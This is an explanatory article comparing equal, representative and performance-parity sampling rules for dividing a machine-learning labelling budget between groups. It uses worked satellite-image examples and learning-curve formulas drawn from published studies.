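# Equal sampling, representative sampling and performance parity: how to divide a data budget between groups

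## What are the three rules for choosing whose data to collect?

A machine-learning model that classifies images, transcribes speech or predicts disease usually learns from labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the right answer. Labels cost money, so whoever builds the training dataset has to decide how many to buy and where to buy them. The second decision matters because one model often serves several groups of people or places, and tends to serve some worse than others. Builders commonly use one of three rules: take the same number of examples from every group, match each group's share of the population, or keep buying from whichever group the model currently serves worst. *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues, 2022) compares the three.

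The running example is a model that spots deforestation in satellite images of four countries. Suppose the builder has $1,000 to spend on labelling, which costs $1 per image in Countries 1, 2 and 4 and $2 per image in Country 3. A funder's request for a diverse dataset would rule out very little. Two hundred images from each country would be diverse, and so would a dataset that divides the images in proportion to land area, or one that includes every type of forest but takes most of its images from Country 1.

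*Mapping on a Budget* (Betti, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) describes how Togo's Ministry of Agriculture faces this problem. The ministry surveys only 2,000 households a year and wants to use the answers to train a satellite model that maps farming across the country. The next survey has a small budget for extra households, and remote ones cost more to reach, so the ministry needs a more specific rule than "be diverse" to decide which villages to visit.

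Dataset makers rarely define "diverse". Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as diverse, and found an explicit justification of the need for diverse data in only 52.9% of them. "Diverse" could refer to clothing, weather, ethnicity or verbs.

Choosing the dataset with the highest diversity score doesn't solve this either. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, trained chest X-ray classifiers on five versions of one hospital's data: everything, women only, men only, and each of two scanners alone. Most of their image metrics, and their metric for patient metadata, correlated only weakly (0.4 or less) with how well the classifier performed. The one image metric that correlated more strongly compares the training images with a reference set. The correlations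 come from ranking only five versions, so their exact values deserve little weight. But the result fits the satellite case, where nobody can judge the mix of countries without first deciding what the mix is for.

### The basic terms

- A *group* is a part of the population for which the builder measures performance separately. In the satellite case each country is a group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, assume that groups do not overlap and together cover the whole population, which keeps the arithmetic simple.
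- The *allocation* is the number of training examples collected from each group, written $n = (n_1, \dots, n_K)$ for $K$ groups. Two hundred images from each of four countries is the allocation (200, 200, 200, 200).
- The *budget*, $B$, is what the builder can spend, here 1,000 dollars. It can also be a budget of time or effort.
- The *cost per label*, $c_k$, is what one usable example from group $k$ costs. Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, paid online workers a flat four cents per face photo but measured cost in time: a photo of an Indian woman took 105 seconds to find on average, and one of a Black man 68.
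- The *learning curve*, $M_k(n)$, gives group $k$'s expected performance for each possible allocation. The first hundred images from a country might add ten points of accuracy and the next hundred only three. Some curves are nearly flat, since, as *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) argues, more data from a group does not always improve results for that group.
- *Transfer between groups* is the effect of one group's data on the model's performance for another. It can help or hurt. When Tae and Whang added photos of white men only, the model's error fell for white women and rose for most of the other groups.
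- *Utility*, $U$, is the score the builder wants to maximise, usually a weighted sum of the groups' performances, $U = \sum_k a_k M_k(n)$. A builder who cares half as much again about Country 4, perhaps because its regulators will act on what the model finds, sets the weights to (1, 1, 1, 1.5).

The builder must choose the allocation that maximizes $U$ while keeping the total cost, $\sum_k c_k n_k$, within $B$. Solving this problem directly requires knowing the learning curves, which the builder usually doesn't know before collecting any data. The three rules are ways to choose an allocation without knowing them.

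### The rules as formulas

*Equal sampling* takes the same number of examples from every group. If that number is $m$, the bill comes to $m$ times the sum of the costs, so spending the whole budget gives

$$n_k = \frac{B}{\sum_j c_j} \quad \text{for every group } k.$$

In the satellite case, one image from each of the four countries costs 5 dollars in total, so equal sampling with a budget of 1,000 dollars gives 200 images per country. Equal sampling differs from equal spending, since 400 of the 1,000 dollars go to Country 3. A builder who spent 250 dollars in each country would get 125 images from Country 3 and 250 from each of the others.

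The formula assumes that the builder starts with no data. If the builder already has some, "equal" could mean equal purchases or equal final totals, and Tae and Whang treat these as two separate baselines. Suppose the builder has 100 images of Country 1. Under equal purchases, the builder buys 200 new images per country, which leaves Country 1 with 300 and the others with 200. Under equal totals, the builder buys 120 images of Country 1 and 220 of each of the others, so that all four have 220.

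*Representative sampling* takes examples in proportion to each group's share of a chosen population. If group $k$'s share is $p_k$, then

$$n_k = \frac{p_k B}{\sum_j p_j c_j}.$$

The denominator is the average price of an example when the groups appear in their population proportions. Dividing the budget by this price gives the size of the dataset, and multiplying that size by $p_k$ gives the number of examples from group $k$. In Cai and colleagues' example, population is measured by land area. Countries 1 to 3 each cover 2 million square kilometres, and Country 4 covers 1 million. The average price is 9/7 of a dollar, or about 1.29 dollars, so the budget buys about 778 images, with roughly 222 from each of the large countries and 111 from the small one.

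In both formulas, costs affect only how many examples the budget can buy. If the price of a label in Country 3 rose to ten dollars, the dataset would shrink under either rule, but its proportions would stay the same. Both are *fixed rules* because the builder sets the group proportions before collecting any data.

*Performance parity sampling* has no formula for the final allocation. It is a loop:

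1. Buy a small starting sample from every group and train a model on it.
2. Measure the model's performance for each group, on examples kept out of the training data.
3. Buy the next batch from the group with the lowest score. In symbols, find $k^* = \arg\min_k M_k(n)$ and spend $s$ dollars there, which adds $s / c_{k^*}$ examples.
4. Retrain the model and go back to step 2, until the money runs out.

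This is a form of *adaptive allocation*, in which the data collected so far determine where to collect next. Jacob Abernethy and colleagues developed a theory of it that focuses on raising performance for the worst-off group. Unlike the fixed rules, it requires enough test examples from every group to tell which one is doing worst, and those need labels too. It also requires collecting data in rounds. This is easy with online workers, but Betti and colleagues point out that fieldwork usually takes place in a single round, planned in advance.

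Each rule makes something different equal across groups. Equal sampling equalises the number of examples. Representative sampling equalises sampling rates. In the satellite case, it collects about 111 images per million square kilometres in every country, while under equal sampling the rate is 100 in each large country and 200 in the small one. Performance parity sampling tries to equalise results, though the budget may run out first. Any of these could reasonably be called equal treatment. The three rules give the same allocation if the groups are the same size, are equally easy to learn and help each other to the same degree. Otherwise the builder has to choose, and, as Cai and colleagues stress, treating groups equally at the sampling stage does not guarantee them equal outcomes.

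### Representative of what?

The shares $p_k$ have to come from somewhere. Land area is one choice for the satellite model. Suppose the builder uses residents instead, and that 10% of them live in Country 1, 10% in Country 2, 20% in Country 3 and 60% in Country 4. The same formula and the same 1,000 dollars now buy these images:

| Reference population | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Total |
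|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land area | 222 | 222 | 222 | 111 | 778 |
| Residents | 83 | 83 | 167 | 500 | 833 |

(The rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.) Country 4 goes from the smallest allocation to the largest, even though both datasets are "representative". For deforestation, land area looks like the better choice, and forest area might be better still. For a model that estimates household poverty from the same images, the number of residents would make more sense.

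Cai and colleagues use a different reference population in a second example, which is about predicting disease risk from DNA. They use the shares of Black and non-Hispanic white people in the 2020 US census, because they imagine a health programme in the United States. The same programme in Nigeria would need a very different mix.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) offers a sensible default, which is to train on data that represent the population to which the algorithm will be applied. For a commercial product, that population is the expected users, who may differ from residents. They may also change after launch, so a dataset can stop being representative even if nobody alters it. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) notes that a perfect match to one population "says nothing about performance" in another. For surgical data, *Current validation practice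 undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends naming the target population and not using data from US patients alone to generalise to Asia.

A builder can also pick a reference population by accident, by buying new data in the same proportions as the old data. Tae and Whang considered this method as a baseline but dropped it because it doesn't correct any bias in the old data. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) points out that a sample can match its population on one characteristic but not on another. For example, the satellite dataset could have the right mix of countries and still contain only dry-season images.

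### A miniature or full coverage

Even after the builder has chosen a population, "representative" can mean two different things. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, distinguish a sample that is a miniature of the population, with every part in its true proportion, from one that covers the population, with every relevant kind of case present in any proportion. Native Americans make up 0.9% of the paper's Californian census records, so a miniature of 1,000 people would contain about nine, which is very few to learn from. A coverage sample would deliberately include more.

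Representative sampling, as defined by the formula above, produces a miniature of the population. Equal sampling is a crude way to get coverage, because it keeps any group from having only a few examples but doesn't ensure variety within a group. People who describe datasets mostly seem to have coverage in mind. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard checked 108 papers that introduced datasets at a 2021 machine-learning conference and found the coverage idea in 61% of them and the miniature idea in 14%. So someone who asks for "representative data" may well be unhappy with a proportional sample.

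Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also tested the two kinds of sample, using a simple model that predicts income from census records. They drew samples of about 31,000 people from about 157,000 Californians. The miniature matched the state on age, sex and race, while one of the coverage samples favoured people with unusual combinations of characteristics. When the models were tested on other Californians, the miniature did better, with a squared error of 0.79 against 0.83 for the coverage sample. When they were tested on the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage sample did better in 41 of the 50. This suggests that a miniature is likely to give better average performance when the builder knows where the model will be used, and that coverage offers some protection when the builder doesn't. However, data were plentiful in this test, and training on all 157,000 people barely improved on the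 miniature, so the experiment is weak evidence about what would happen with a builder who can afford only 1,000 labels.

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the ambiguity to 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed that an "approximate miniature" could stand in for a full count of the population. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the method of sampling instead of the sample. In his view, a survey can deliberately oversample a small group and still use a representative method. Later survey practice requires the statistician to know each person's chance of selection, so that weights can correct for unequal chances afterwards.

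### Collecting data and reweighting it

Machine-learning developers can apply the same kind of correction to data they already have. If a group makes up 20% of the population but 2% of the dataset, the developer can count each of its examples ten times as heavily during training. This *reweighting* changes how much existing examples count, whereas allocation is the choice of which examples to collect. Reweighting needs no new labels, but it adds no new information about the group, and large weights on a few examples can make the results unstable. Rolf and colleagues found that reweighting can help when a group is scarce in the data, but less than starting with a well-allocated dataset.

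Matching the data to the population can still be worthwhile after the budget is spent. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, simulated detectors of offensive language trained on labels from an unrepresentative pool of annotators. The skewed pool hardly affected accuracy, but it made the models' probability estimates less reliable. Duplicating labels from under-represented annotators until the pool matched the population fixed this problem.

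## What does each rule deliver in a worked example?

In the satellite case, the three rules produce three different datasets. To predict which would train the best model, the builder would need a learning curve for every country. Cai and colleagues made up a set of curves for this purpose, so readers can calculate what each rule delivers. Because the curves are fictional, the example shows what can happen under each rule, but not how often it happens.

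### The assumed learning curves

The budget is still 1,000 dollars, and an image still costs 1 dollar in Countries 1, 2 and 4 and 2 dollars in Country 3. Cai and colleagues set each country's score to the square root of its effective number of images. An image counts as one full image in its own country and as 0.3 of an image in each of the others. The exception is Country 2, where even a local image counts as only 0.5. The scores for the first two countries are therefore

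$$M_1 = \sqrt{n_1 + 0.3n_2 + 0.3n_3 + 0.3n_4}, \qquad M_2 = \sqrt{0.3n_1 + 0.5n_2 + 0.3n_3 + 0.3n_4}.$$

Countries 3 and 4 follow the same pattern as Country 1. The square root gives diminishing returns, so doubling a score takes four times as many effective images. The scores have no natural unit (a score of 20 does not mean 20% accuracy), so only comparisons between them are meaningful.

The sums are quicker if we start with the total number of images the builder buys, $N$. Every country gets $0.3N$ effective images, wherever the images come from. Each local image adds another 0.7, or 0.2 in Country 2. A country's score is the square root of its total effective images.

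### The four allocations

*Equal sampling* allocates 200 images to each country, 800 in all. (The paper lists five entries of 200, but there are four countries, and its scores match four.) Every country gets 0.3 × 800 = 240 effective images from the total. Countries 1, 3 and 4 each gain another 0.7 × 200 = 140 from their own images, for a total of 380 and a score of 19.5. Country 2 gains only 0.2 × 200 = 40, for a total of 280 and a score of 16.7.

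*Representative sampling* by land area buys 778 images (222 from each large country and 111 from Country 4), so the shared part is about 233. Countries 1 and 3 each get 389 effective images (square root 19.7), Country 2 gets 278 (16.7) and Country 4 gets 311 (17.6).

For *performance parity sampling*, Cai and colleagues give the scores but not the allocation, which must be calculated from their formula. The shared part is the same for every country, so the scores are equal when the local parts are equal. If Countries 1, 3 and 4 each supply $x$ images, Country 2 must supply $0.7x / 0.2 = 3.5x$. The total cost is $x + 3.5x + 2x + x = 7.5x$, and setting it to 1,000 dollars gives $x \approx 133$. The builder buys 133 images from each of Countries 1, 3 and 4 and 467 from Country 2. All four countries then have about 353 effective images and a score of 18.8.

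The last allocation follows none of the rules. It is the one that Cai and colleagues found by maximising the average score directly: 500 images from Country 1, 500 from Country 4 and none from the other two. To check it, suppose the builder had one more dollar. Worked from the paper's formula, spending it in Country 1 or 4 would add about 0.043 to the sum of the four scores. In Country 2 it would add 0.035, and in Country 3, where a dollar buys half an image, 0.025. So moving money into Country 2 or 3 would lower the average. With curves that flatten steadily, as these do, an allocation that no small shift can improve is the best one available. (A builder who doesn't know the curves would have to estimate these gains from the data.)

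| Strategy | Images from Countries 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total images | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 800 | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Representative | 222, 222, 222, 111 | 778 | 19.7 | 16.7 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Performance parity | 133, 467, 133, 133 | 867 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Best average | 500, 0, 0, 500 | 1,000 | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |

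The scores and averages come from Cai and colleagues' table. The three rules are within half a point of one another, and the best-average allocation is about 14% ahead of equal sampling. Under these curves, a builder who used equal sampling would need about 1,300 dollars to reach the average that the best allocation reaches with 1,000 (again calculated from the formula).

Cai and colleagues attribute part of the gain to avoiding expensive labels. That explains why Country 3 gets nothing, but not why Country 2 gets nothing, since its images cost no more than any other country's. Country 2 gets nothing because its images improve the model's performance on Country 2 less than other countries' images improve performance on their own countries, and they help the remaining countries no more than any other image would.

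### Two countries without data

Country 2 scores higher when the builder buys none of its images (17.3) than when the builder buys 200 of them (16.7), because the same money buys more images elsewhere. Compared with equal sampling, the best-average allocation replaces 200 local images with foreign ones, each worth 0.2 less to Country 2, for a loss of 40 effective images. It also adds another 200 foreign images, each worth 0.3 to Country 2, for a gain of 60. The effective number therefore rises from 280 to 300. Representative sampling buys 222 images in Country 2 but leaves it slightly worse off than equal sampling does, with an effective number of 278.

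The same trade leaves Country 3 worse off. It gains the same 60 effective images from the larger dataset but loses 200 × 0.7 = 140 because it has no local images. Its effective number falls from 380 to 300, and its score falls from 19.5 to 17.3.

Country 2's gain from the (500, 0, 0, 500) allocation is sensitive to the assumption that a foreign image counts as 0.3 of an image. If it counted as $t$ instead, Country 2 would have $1{,}000t$ effective images under that allocation and $600t + 100$ under equal sampling. The first number is larger only when $t$ is above 0.25, so lowering the invented value of 0.3 slightly, to below 0.25, would reverse the result.

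### Which strategy is best?

The best strategy depends on what the builder wants from the model. The table below compares the four strategies on the plain average, an average weighted by each country's land area, performance in the worst-served country, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served countries. The paper does not report the area-weighted averages or the gaps, so they are calculated here from its formula.

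| Strategy | Plain average | Area-weighted average | Worst-off performance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 18.8 (joint 2nd) | 18.7 (3rd) | 16.7 (joint 3rd) | 2.8 (2nd) |
| Representative | 18.4 (4th) | 18.6 (4th) | 16.7 (joint 3rd) | 3.1 (3rd) |
| Performance parity | 18.8 (joint 2nd) | 18.8 (2nd) | 18.8 (1st) | 0 (1st) |
| Best average | 21.4 (1st) | 20.8 (1st) | 17.3 (2nd) | 8.2 (4th) |

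The most surprising result is probably that representative sampling comes last on the area-weighted average, though only slightly. This criterion ought to suit it best, because both weight countries by land area. Representative sampling spends 444 dollars on Country 3's expensive images, which leaves it with the smallest dataset of the four, and it buys another 222 images in Country 2, where local data help least. Even if we value each country's results in proportion to its area, collecting images in that proportion is a poor way to improve the average in this example.

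By the formula, spending all 1,000 dollars in Country 1 gives the highest area-weighted average, because Country 1 is large, its data is cheap, and its score rises quickly with more data. This allocation is far from proportional to area, and few funders would call the resulting dataset representative. Country 1 scores 31.6, the other three countries score 17.3, and the area-weighted average is 21.4.

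Matching the population can also fall short in an example without invented learning curves. In *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026) imagine a researcher with 1,000 dollars who wants to estimate the average body mass index of a state's adults, 25% of whom are physically active. A rural clinic has the same mix as the state but charges 2 dollars per measurement. An urban clinic charges 1 dollar, but 80% of its patients are active. Matching the state means taking 500 people from the rural clinic. The best plan takes 424 rural and 152 urban patients, averages active and inactive people separately, and weights the two averages by the state's proportions.

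Harding and colleagues measure a sample's value by the size of the perfectly matched sample that would give an equally precise estimate. By their formula, the best plan is worth about 529 people and the matched one is worth 500. The best plan is again better than the matched one, but only by about 6%, a much smaller gap than in the four-country example. Spending the whole budget at the cheap urban clinic would be worse than either plan, because the 1,000 measurements it buys are worth only about 346 people.

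Performance parity sampling gives the worst-off country the highest score possible with this budget. The proof uses a weighted sum of the effective numbers of images in Countries 1 to 4, with weights of 8, 28, 61 and 8. With these weights, a dollar adds exactly 37.1 to the sum in any country. A dollar spent in Country 1 adds 8 there and 0.3 × (28 + 61 + 8) = 29.1 elsewhere. In Country 3, a dollar buys half an image, which adds (61 + 0.3 × 44) / 2 = 37.1. Every allocation that uses up the budget therefore has a sum of 37,100. Dividing by the total of the weights, 105, gives a weighted average of about 353 effective images. The lowest country can't be above the average, so no allocation can lift all four countries above 353, which corresponds to the score of 18.8 that parity sampling reaches.

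This fits the rule's origins. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy et al., 2022) proves that, for some simple models such as linear and logistic regression, its version of the rule converges to the solution where the worst-off group performs as well as possible.

The same sum is fixed once the budget is spent, so raising one country's score always means lowering another's. No other allocation would therefore be better for every country than equal sampling or representative sampling, even though representative sampling comes last or joint last on three of the four criteria. Someone who cares enough about Country 3 could defend either rule against the best-average allocation.

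The harder choice is between parity and the best average. Moving from the best-average allocation to parity raises the scores of Countries 2 and 3 by about 1.5 points each and lowers those of Countries 1 and 4 by about 6.7 points each. If these are the only two options, a builder should choose parity only if a point in Countries 2 and 3 is worth at least about four and a half times as much as a point in Countries 1 and 4. That is a strong preference, though not an absurd one, especially if a score below 18 would make the maps useless.

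The gap is the weakest of the four criteria when used alone, because a builder can close it by lowering the scores of the better-served countries. Cai and colleagues give the example of three groups that could score either 1, 1 and 1 or 2, 3 and 4. Every group does better in the second case, but a builder who penalises inequality heavily enough would choose the first. They suggest adding up the logarithms of the scores instead. A gain for a low-scoring group then counts for more than the same gain for a high-scoring one, and improving every group's score always raises the total.

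### Giving Country 4 more weight

Cai and colleagues also calculate that if the builder gives Country 4 a weight of 1.5 and the others a weight of 1, the best allocation becomes (143, 0, 0, 857).

The builder still buys 1,000 images from Countries 1 and 4, which together have 1,300 effective images. The right split makes an extra image worth the same in either country. With a square-root curve, this requires Country 4's score to be 1.5 times Country 1's, so its effective number must be 1.5² = 2.25 times as large. Splitting 1,300 in that ratio gives Country 1 400 effective images and Country 4 900, for scores of 20 and 30. The scores for Countries 2 and 3 stay at 17.3.

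A fairly mild preference has given Country 4 six times as many images as Country 1. Compared with the even split, Country 4 gains 4.5 points and Country 1 loses 5.5. The weighted average is 22.1, against 18.9 for equal sampling, 18.8 for parity and 18.3 for representative sampling. The old (500, 0, 0, 500) allocation would achieve most of that lead, scoring 21.9 under the new weights by the paper's formula. A builder who got the weight somewhat wrong would therefore lose little on average, although the results for Countries 1 and 4 would change noticeably.

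### How much depends on the invented curves?

The most important assumption is that a foreign image is worth 0.3 of an image everywhere. If it were worth nothing, the best-average allocation would be about (333, 167, 83, 333), so the builder would buy from all four countries, including the expensive one. Its average would be 13.7, against 13.1 for equal sampling, 12.9 for parity and 12.7 for representative sampling. The order hardly changes, and the lead over equal sampling shrinks to about 4%. But at the original settings, the best-average allocation gave the worst-off country a higher score than either fixed rule did. Without transfer, it gives Countries 2 and 3 only 9.1, below the minimum of 10.0 under equal sampling and 10.5 under representative sampling.

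Studies of crop mapping, a similar task, disagree about how well models transfer between regions. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that models trained on one country or region get substantially worse when used elsewhere without adaptation. *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* (2025) reports that maps of a new region are often feasible without local labels. However, its tests were mostly in relatively rich countries, and transfer failed when the training region lacked the variety found in the new one. Cai and colleagues' formula doesn't account for variety. It counts the thousandth image from Country 1 as just as useful for Country 3 as the first image from Country 4, which makes the all-in-Country-1 allocation look safer than it would be in practice.

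Real learning curves also differ from one another more than these do. Rolf and colleagues fitted curves to two groups in each of five datasets, splitting each group's error into a part that shrinks with the group's own data, a part that shrinks with the total amount of data, and a part that remains however much data there is. Doubling the group's own data would cut the first part by about 31% for pictures of vehicles, but by about 1% for women in a set of census records. Transfer could run in only one direction. In photos of skin lesions, data from the other age group helped with people under 55 but made almost no difference for older people. Rolf and colleagues warn against taking these imprecise estimates literally, but the estimates give little support to a single square-root curve with the same transfer between every pair of groups.

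Betti and colleagues tested a decision closer to the builder's, using real satellite images and simulated surveys in which labels cost more in regions that the first survey had skipped. One strategy was to buy the cheapest labels first, to get as many as possible. On soil data from Togo, at the largest budget, this produced a model that explained 13% of the variation across the country. Choosing places at random, whatever they cost, raised this to 20%, and weighing coverage against cost raised it to 23%. On household consumption in India, at a mid-sized budget, the figures were 16%, 29% and up to 33%. In the United States, the strategies mostly gave more similar results, which often varied a lot between runs. These tests don't refute the (500, 0, 0, 500) allocation, because it chooses countries by gain per dollar instead of by price. But in Togo and India, buying the cheapest labels first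 produced more labels and a worse map of the whole country.

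## When do equal or representative samples give the best average performance?

The fixed rules did worse in the four-country example partly because images from Country 3 were expensive. Suppose instead that every label costs the same, so the budget buys a fixed number of examples and the builder only has to choose the mix. If two groups are equally hard to learn, the smaller group's best share of the sample usually lies between its population share (representative sampling) and one half (equal sampling). This is true even though the average weights each group by its population share. In experiments, average error often changes so little across this range that the choice of mix mainly affects how well the model performs for each group.

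### A formula for each group's error

Rolf and colleagues model the expected error of group $g$ as

$$\text{error}_g = \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group and $n$ is the total from all groups. This is a learning curve, but it measures error, so lower is better. (Here $p$ is an exponent and not a population share.)

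The three terms match the parts of the error in the previous section. The first shrinks as the group's own data grows, the second shrinks as the total grows, and the third remains however much data is collected. The size of the first term depends on $\sigma_g^2$, and $p$ determines how fast it falls. If $p$ is 0.5, the group needs four times as many examples to halve the first term. The second term represents transfer between groups.

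If the builder trains a separate model for each group, $\tau_g$ is zero, because each model sees only one group's data. If group membership is irrelevant to the task and the model reflects this, $\sigma_g$ is zero and any mix is as good as any other. Rolf and colleagues work out a case in between, in which two groups share every coefficient of a linear model except a constant, as when one group's incomes are higher by a fixed amount. The model needs a group's own data to estimate that group's constant, which contributes an error proportional to $1/n_g$, but it can learn the other coefficients from both groups.

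### The best mix at equal cost

Let $\gamma_g$ be group $g$'s share of the population and $\alpha_g$ its share of the training data, so that $n_g = \alpha_g n$. The population error is the average of the groups' errors, weighted by $\gamma_g$. Since $n$ is fixed, the second and third terms are the same for every mix. The builder only has to minimise

$$\sum_g \gamma_g \sigma_g^2\, \alpha_g^{-p},$$

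with the shares $\alpha_g$ adding up to 1. At the best mix, moving a label from one group to another can't help, so one more label must reduce the population error by the same amount in every group. Taking the derivative, this means that $p\,\gamma_g \sigma_g^2\, \alpha_g^{-(p+1)}$ must equal the same constant for every group. Solving for $\alpha_g$ gives

$$\alpha_g^* = \frac{(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_j (\gamma_j \sigma_j^2)^{1/(p+1)}}.$$

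The sum is convex in the shares, so this is the only minimum. As long as every group has the same exponent $p$, the best shares don't depend on $\tau_g$ or the total number of labels, so the best mix is the same for 1,000 labels as for 100,000.

Suppose one group makes up 80% of the population and the other 20%, with $\sigma^2 = 1$ for both and $p = 0.5$. The exponent $1/(p+1)$ is then 2/3. Raising 0.2 and 0.8 to this power gives 0.342 and 0.862, so the minority's best share is 0.342 / 1.204, or about 28%. With 1,000 labels, the part of the error that depends on the mix is as follows:

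| Mix | Minority labels | Minority error | Majority error | Population error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 200 | 7.07% | 3.54% | 4.24% |
| Best average | 284 | 5.93% | 3.74% | 4.18% |
| Equal | 500 | 4.47% | 4.47% | 4.47% |

Representative sampling comes within 2% of the lowest population error, and equal sampling is about 7% above it. The minority's error varies much more and is 37% lower with equal sampling than with representative sampling.

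### Why a small group should get more than its share

The reason is diminishing returns. Under representative sampling, the minority has 200 labels and the majority has 800. One more label reduces the minority's error eight times as much as it would reduce the majority's, because the minority is on a steeper part of its curve. The minority counts for a quarter as much in the average, so the label lowers the average error twice as much if it goes to the minority. This advantage shrinks as the builder moves labels from the majority to the minority, and it disappears when the minority has about 284. Under equal sampling, an extra label reduces either group's error by the same amount, so it lowers the average more if it goes to the larger group.

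Even without any concern for fairness, a builder who wants the best average, counting every person equally, should oversample the minority in this example. The minority's best share depends on $p$, and would be about 22% if $p$ were 0.1 and 33% if $p$ were 1.

Rolf and colleagues prove a similar result for more than two groups. If $\sigma^2$ is the same for all $K$ groups, any group whose population share is at or below the average, $1/K$, should get at least its population share of the data. But a group above the average shouldn't always get less than its population share. Their counterexample has four groups with 68%, 30%, 1% and 1% of the population, and $p = 1$. The best shares of the data are about 52%, 35%, 6% and 6%. The second group is larger than average and still gets more than its population share, so only the largest group gets less.

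### When is each fixed rule exactly right?

Equal sampling gives the best average performance when $\gamma_g \sigma_g^2$ is the same for every group, which means that a group's difficulty, $\sigma_g^2$, must be inversely proportional to its size. In the 80/20 example, the minority's $\sigma^2$ would have to be four times the majority's.

Representative sampling is optimal when $\sigma_g^2$ is proportional to $\gamma_g^p$, which requires smaller groups to be easier to learn. In the example, the minority's $\sigma^2$ would have to be half the majority's. The best minority share lies between 20% (representative) and 50% (equal) when the minority's $\sigma^2$ is between half and four times the majority's. Outside this range, both rules give the minority too little data or both give it too much. The best share would be about 61% if the minority's $\sigma^2$ were eight times the majority's, and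 about 14% if it were a quarter.

These conditions also depend on how the model uses the data. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study a single linear model that has to serve two groups, even if the true relationship between inputs and outcome differs between them. For example, a lender might have to use one model for all applicants even though the same debts predict default differently in different groups. The best shared model is then a compromise between the best model for each group.

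Representative sampling can be optimal for equally noisy groups if one compromise model has to serve both. If the groups also have the same spread of characteristics, the compromise is a weighted average of the two groups' models. An error in estimating the minority's model is multiplied by 0.2 in this average, and by 0.04 in the squared error. The builder therefore minimises $0.04/n_A + 0.64/n_B$, where $A$ is the minority, and the best minority share is exactly 20%. With a separate model for each group and $p = 1$, the builder would instead minimise $0.2/n_A + 0.8/n_B$, and the best share would be a third.

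This result assumes that the builder already knows how characteristics such as income and debt are distributed in each group. That is often realistic. A lender, for example, sees every applicant's file but learns only some borrowers' outcomes. Estimating the distributions from the labelled sample adds another error. Fallah and colleagues show that equal sampling minimises their bound on this error when the two distributions have similar tails. The error grows as the true relationships between characteristics and outcomes differ more between the groups, which moves the best mix towards equal sampling.

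The simulations agree with the theory. When the distributions were known, the best share of the data for one group was about 71%, against a predicted 73%. When they were unknown, the best share moved from near the group's weight in the average towards one half as the groups diverged. But the allocation rules come from bounds on the worst case, so they are only a rough guide for any particular dataset.

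Which mix does better can also depend on the size of the budget. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) describes a learner that masters a type of situation the first time it appears and learns nothing from it about the other types. The paper compares training mixes for four types that make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the cases in use. With two training examples, copying these proportions prepares the learner for 57.5% of cases on average, against 43.8% for equal proportions. With 20 examples, equal proportions do better, by 99.7% to 97.6%. By the same formula, equal proportions first do better at nine examples. The learner gains most from seeing the common types when the budget is small, but with a large budget it has almost certainly seen them already, and most of the remaining errors are on rare types.

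With only two or five examples, the best plan in Novikov's model leaves out the rarest type. This can't happen in the model of Rolf and colleagues unless $\sigma_g$ is zero, because a group with no examples would have infinite error. But they apply their formula only above a minimum group size, which ranged from 50 to 2,500 examples in their fits, so a builder can't use it to decide whether a handful of labels from a tiny group is worth buying. Novikov's model is too simple to settle this either, because no real group can be mastered from one example, and for most groups, examples from other groups also help.

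### What happened on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues also used their five datasets to test how much the mix matters.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups, with the first group's population share | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | Whether the subject of a photo travels by air or land | Animals (10%) and vehicles | 10,000 |
| ISIC | Whether a skin lesion is malignant | Patients aged 55 or over (43%) and younger patients | 4,092 |
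| Goodreads | A book's rating, from the text of a review | History (38%) and fantasy | 50,000 |
| Mooc | Whether an online student earns a certificate | Students with at most secondary education (16%) and others | 3,897 |
| Adult | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | Women (50%) and men | 10,771 |

For each dataset, the researchers kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the first group's share from 0 to 100% in 25 steps. They trained ten models at each step, with different random samples, and measured the error for each group on separate test data. The image tasks used neural networks, Goodreads used logistic regression, and the other two used random forests, which combine many decision trees. The population shares partly reflect the researchers' choices. For example, nobody knows what proportion of photos show animals, so the researchers set it at 10%.

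Population error barely changed across intermediate mixes in all five datasets, although each group's error could change considerably. Population error rose at the extremes, especially in the image tasks. On CIFAR-4, it rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training data, and on ISIC when older patients made up less than 20%. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* found a similar pattern in chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. Within ten percentage points of either extreme, a group's error changed about twice as fast with its share as over the whole range.

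The formula gives a curve of the same shape. In the 80/20 example, any minority share from about 19% to 40% keeps the mix-dependent part of the population error within 2% of its minimum. A share of 5% raises it by 30%, and a share of 1% more than doubles it. A builder who slightly misses the best mix therefore loses little average performance, but one who nearly leaves a group out can lose a lot. Within the flat region, the builder can choose the mix that best serves a particular group with almost no loss in average performance.

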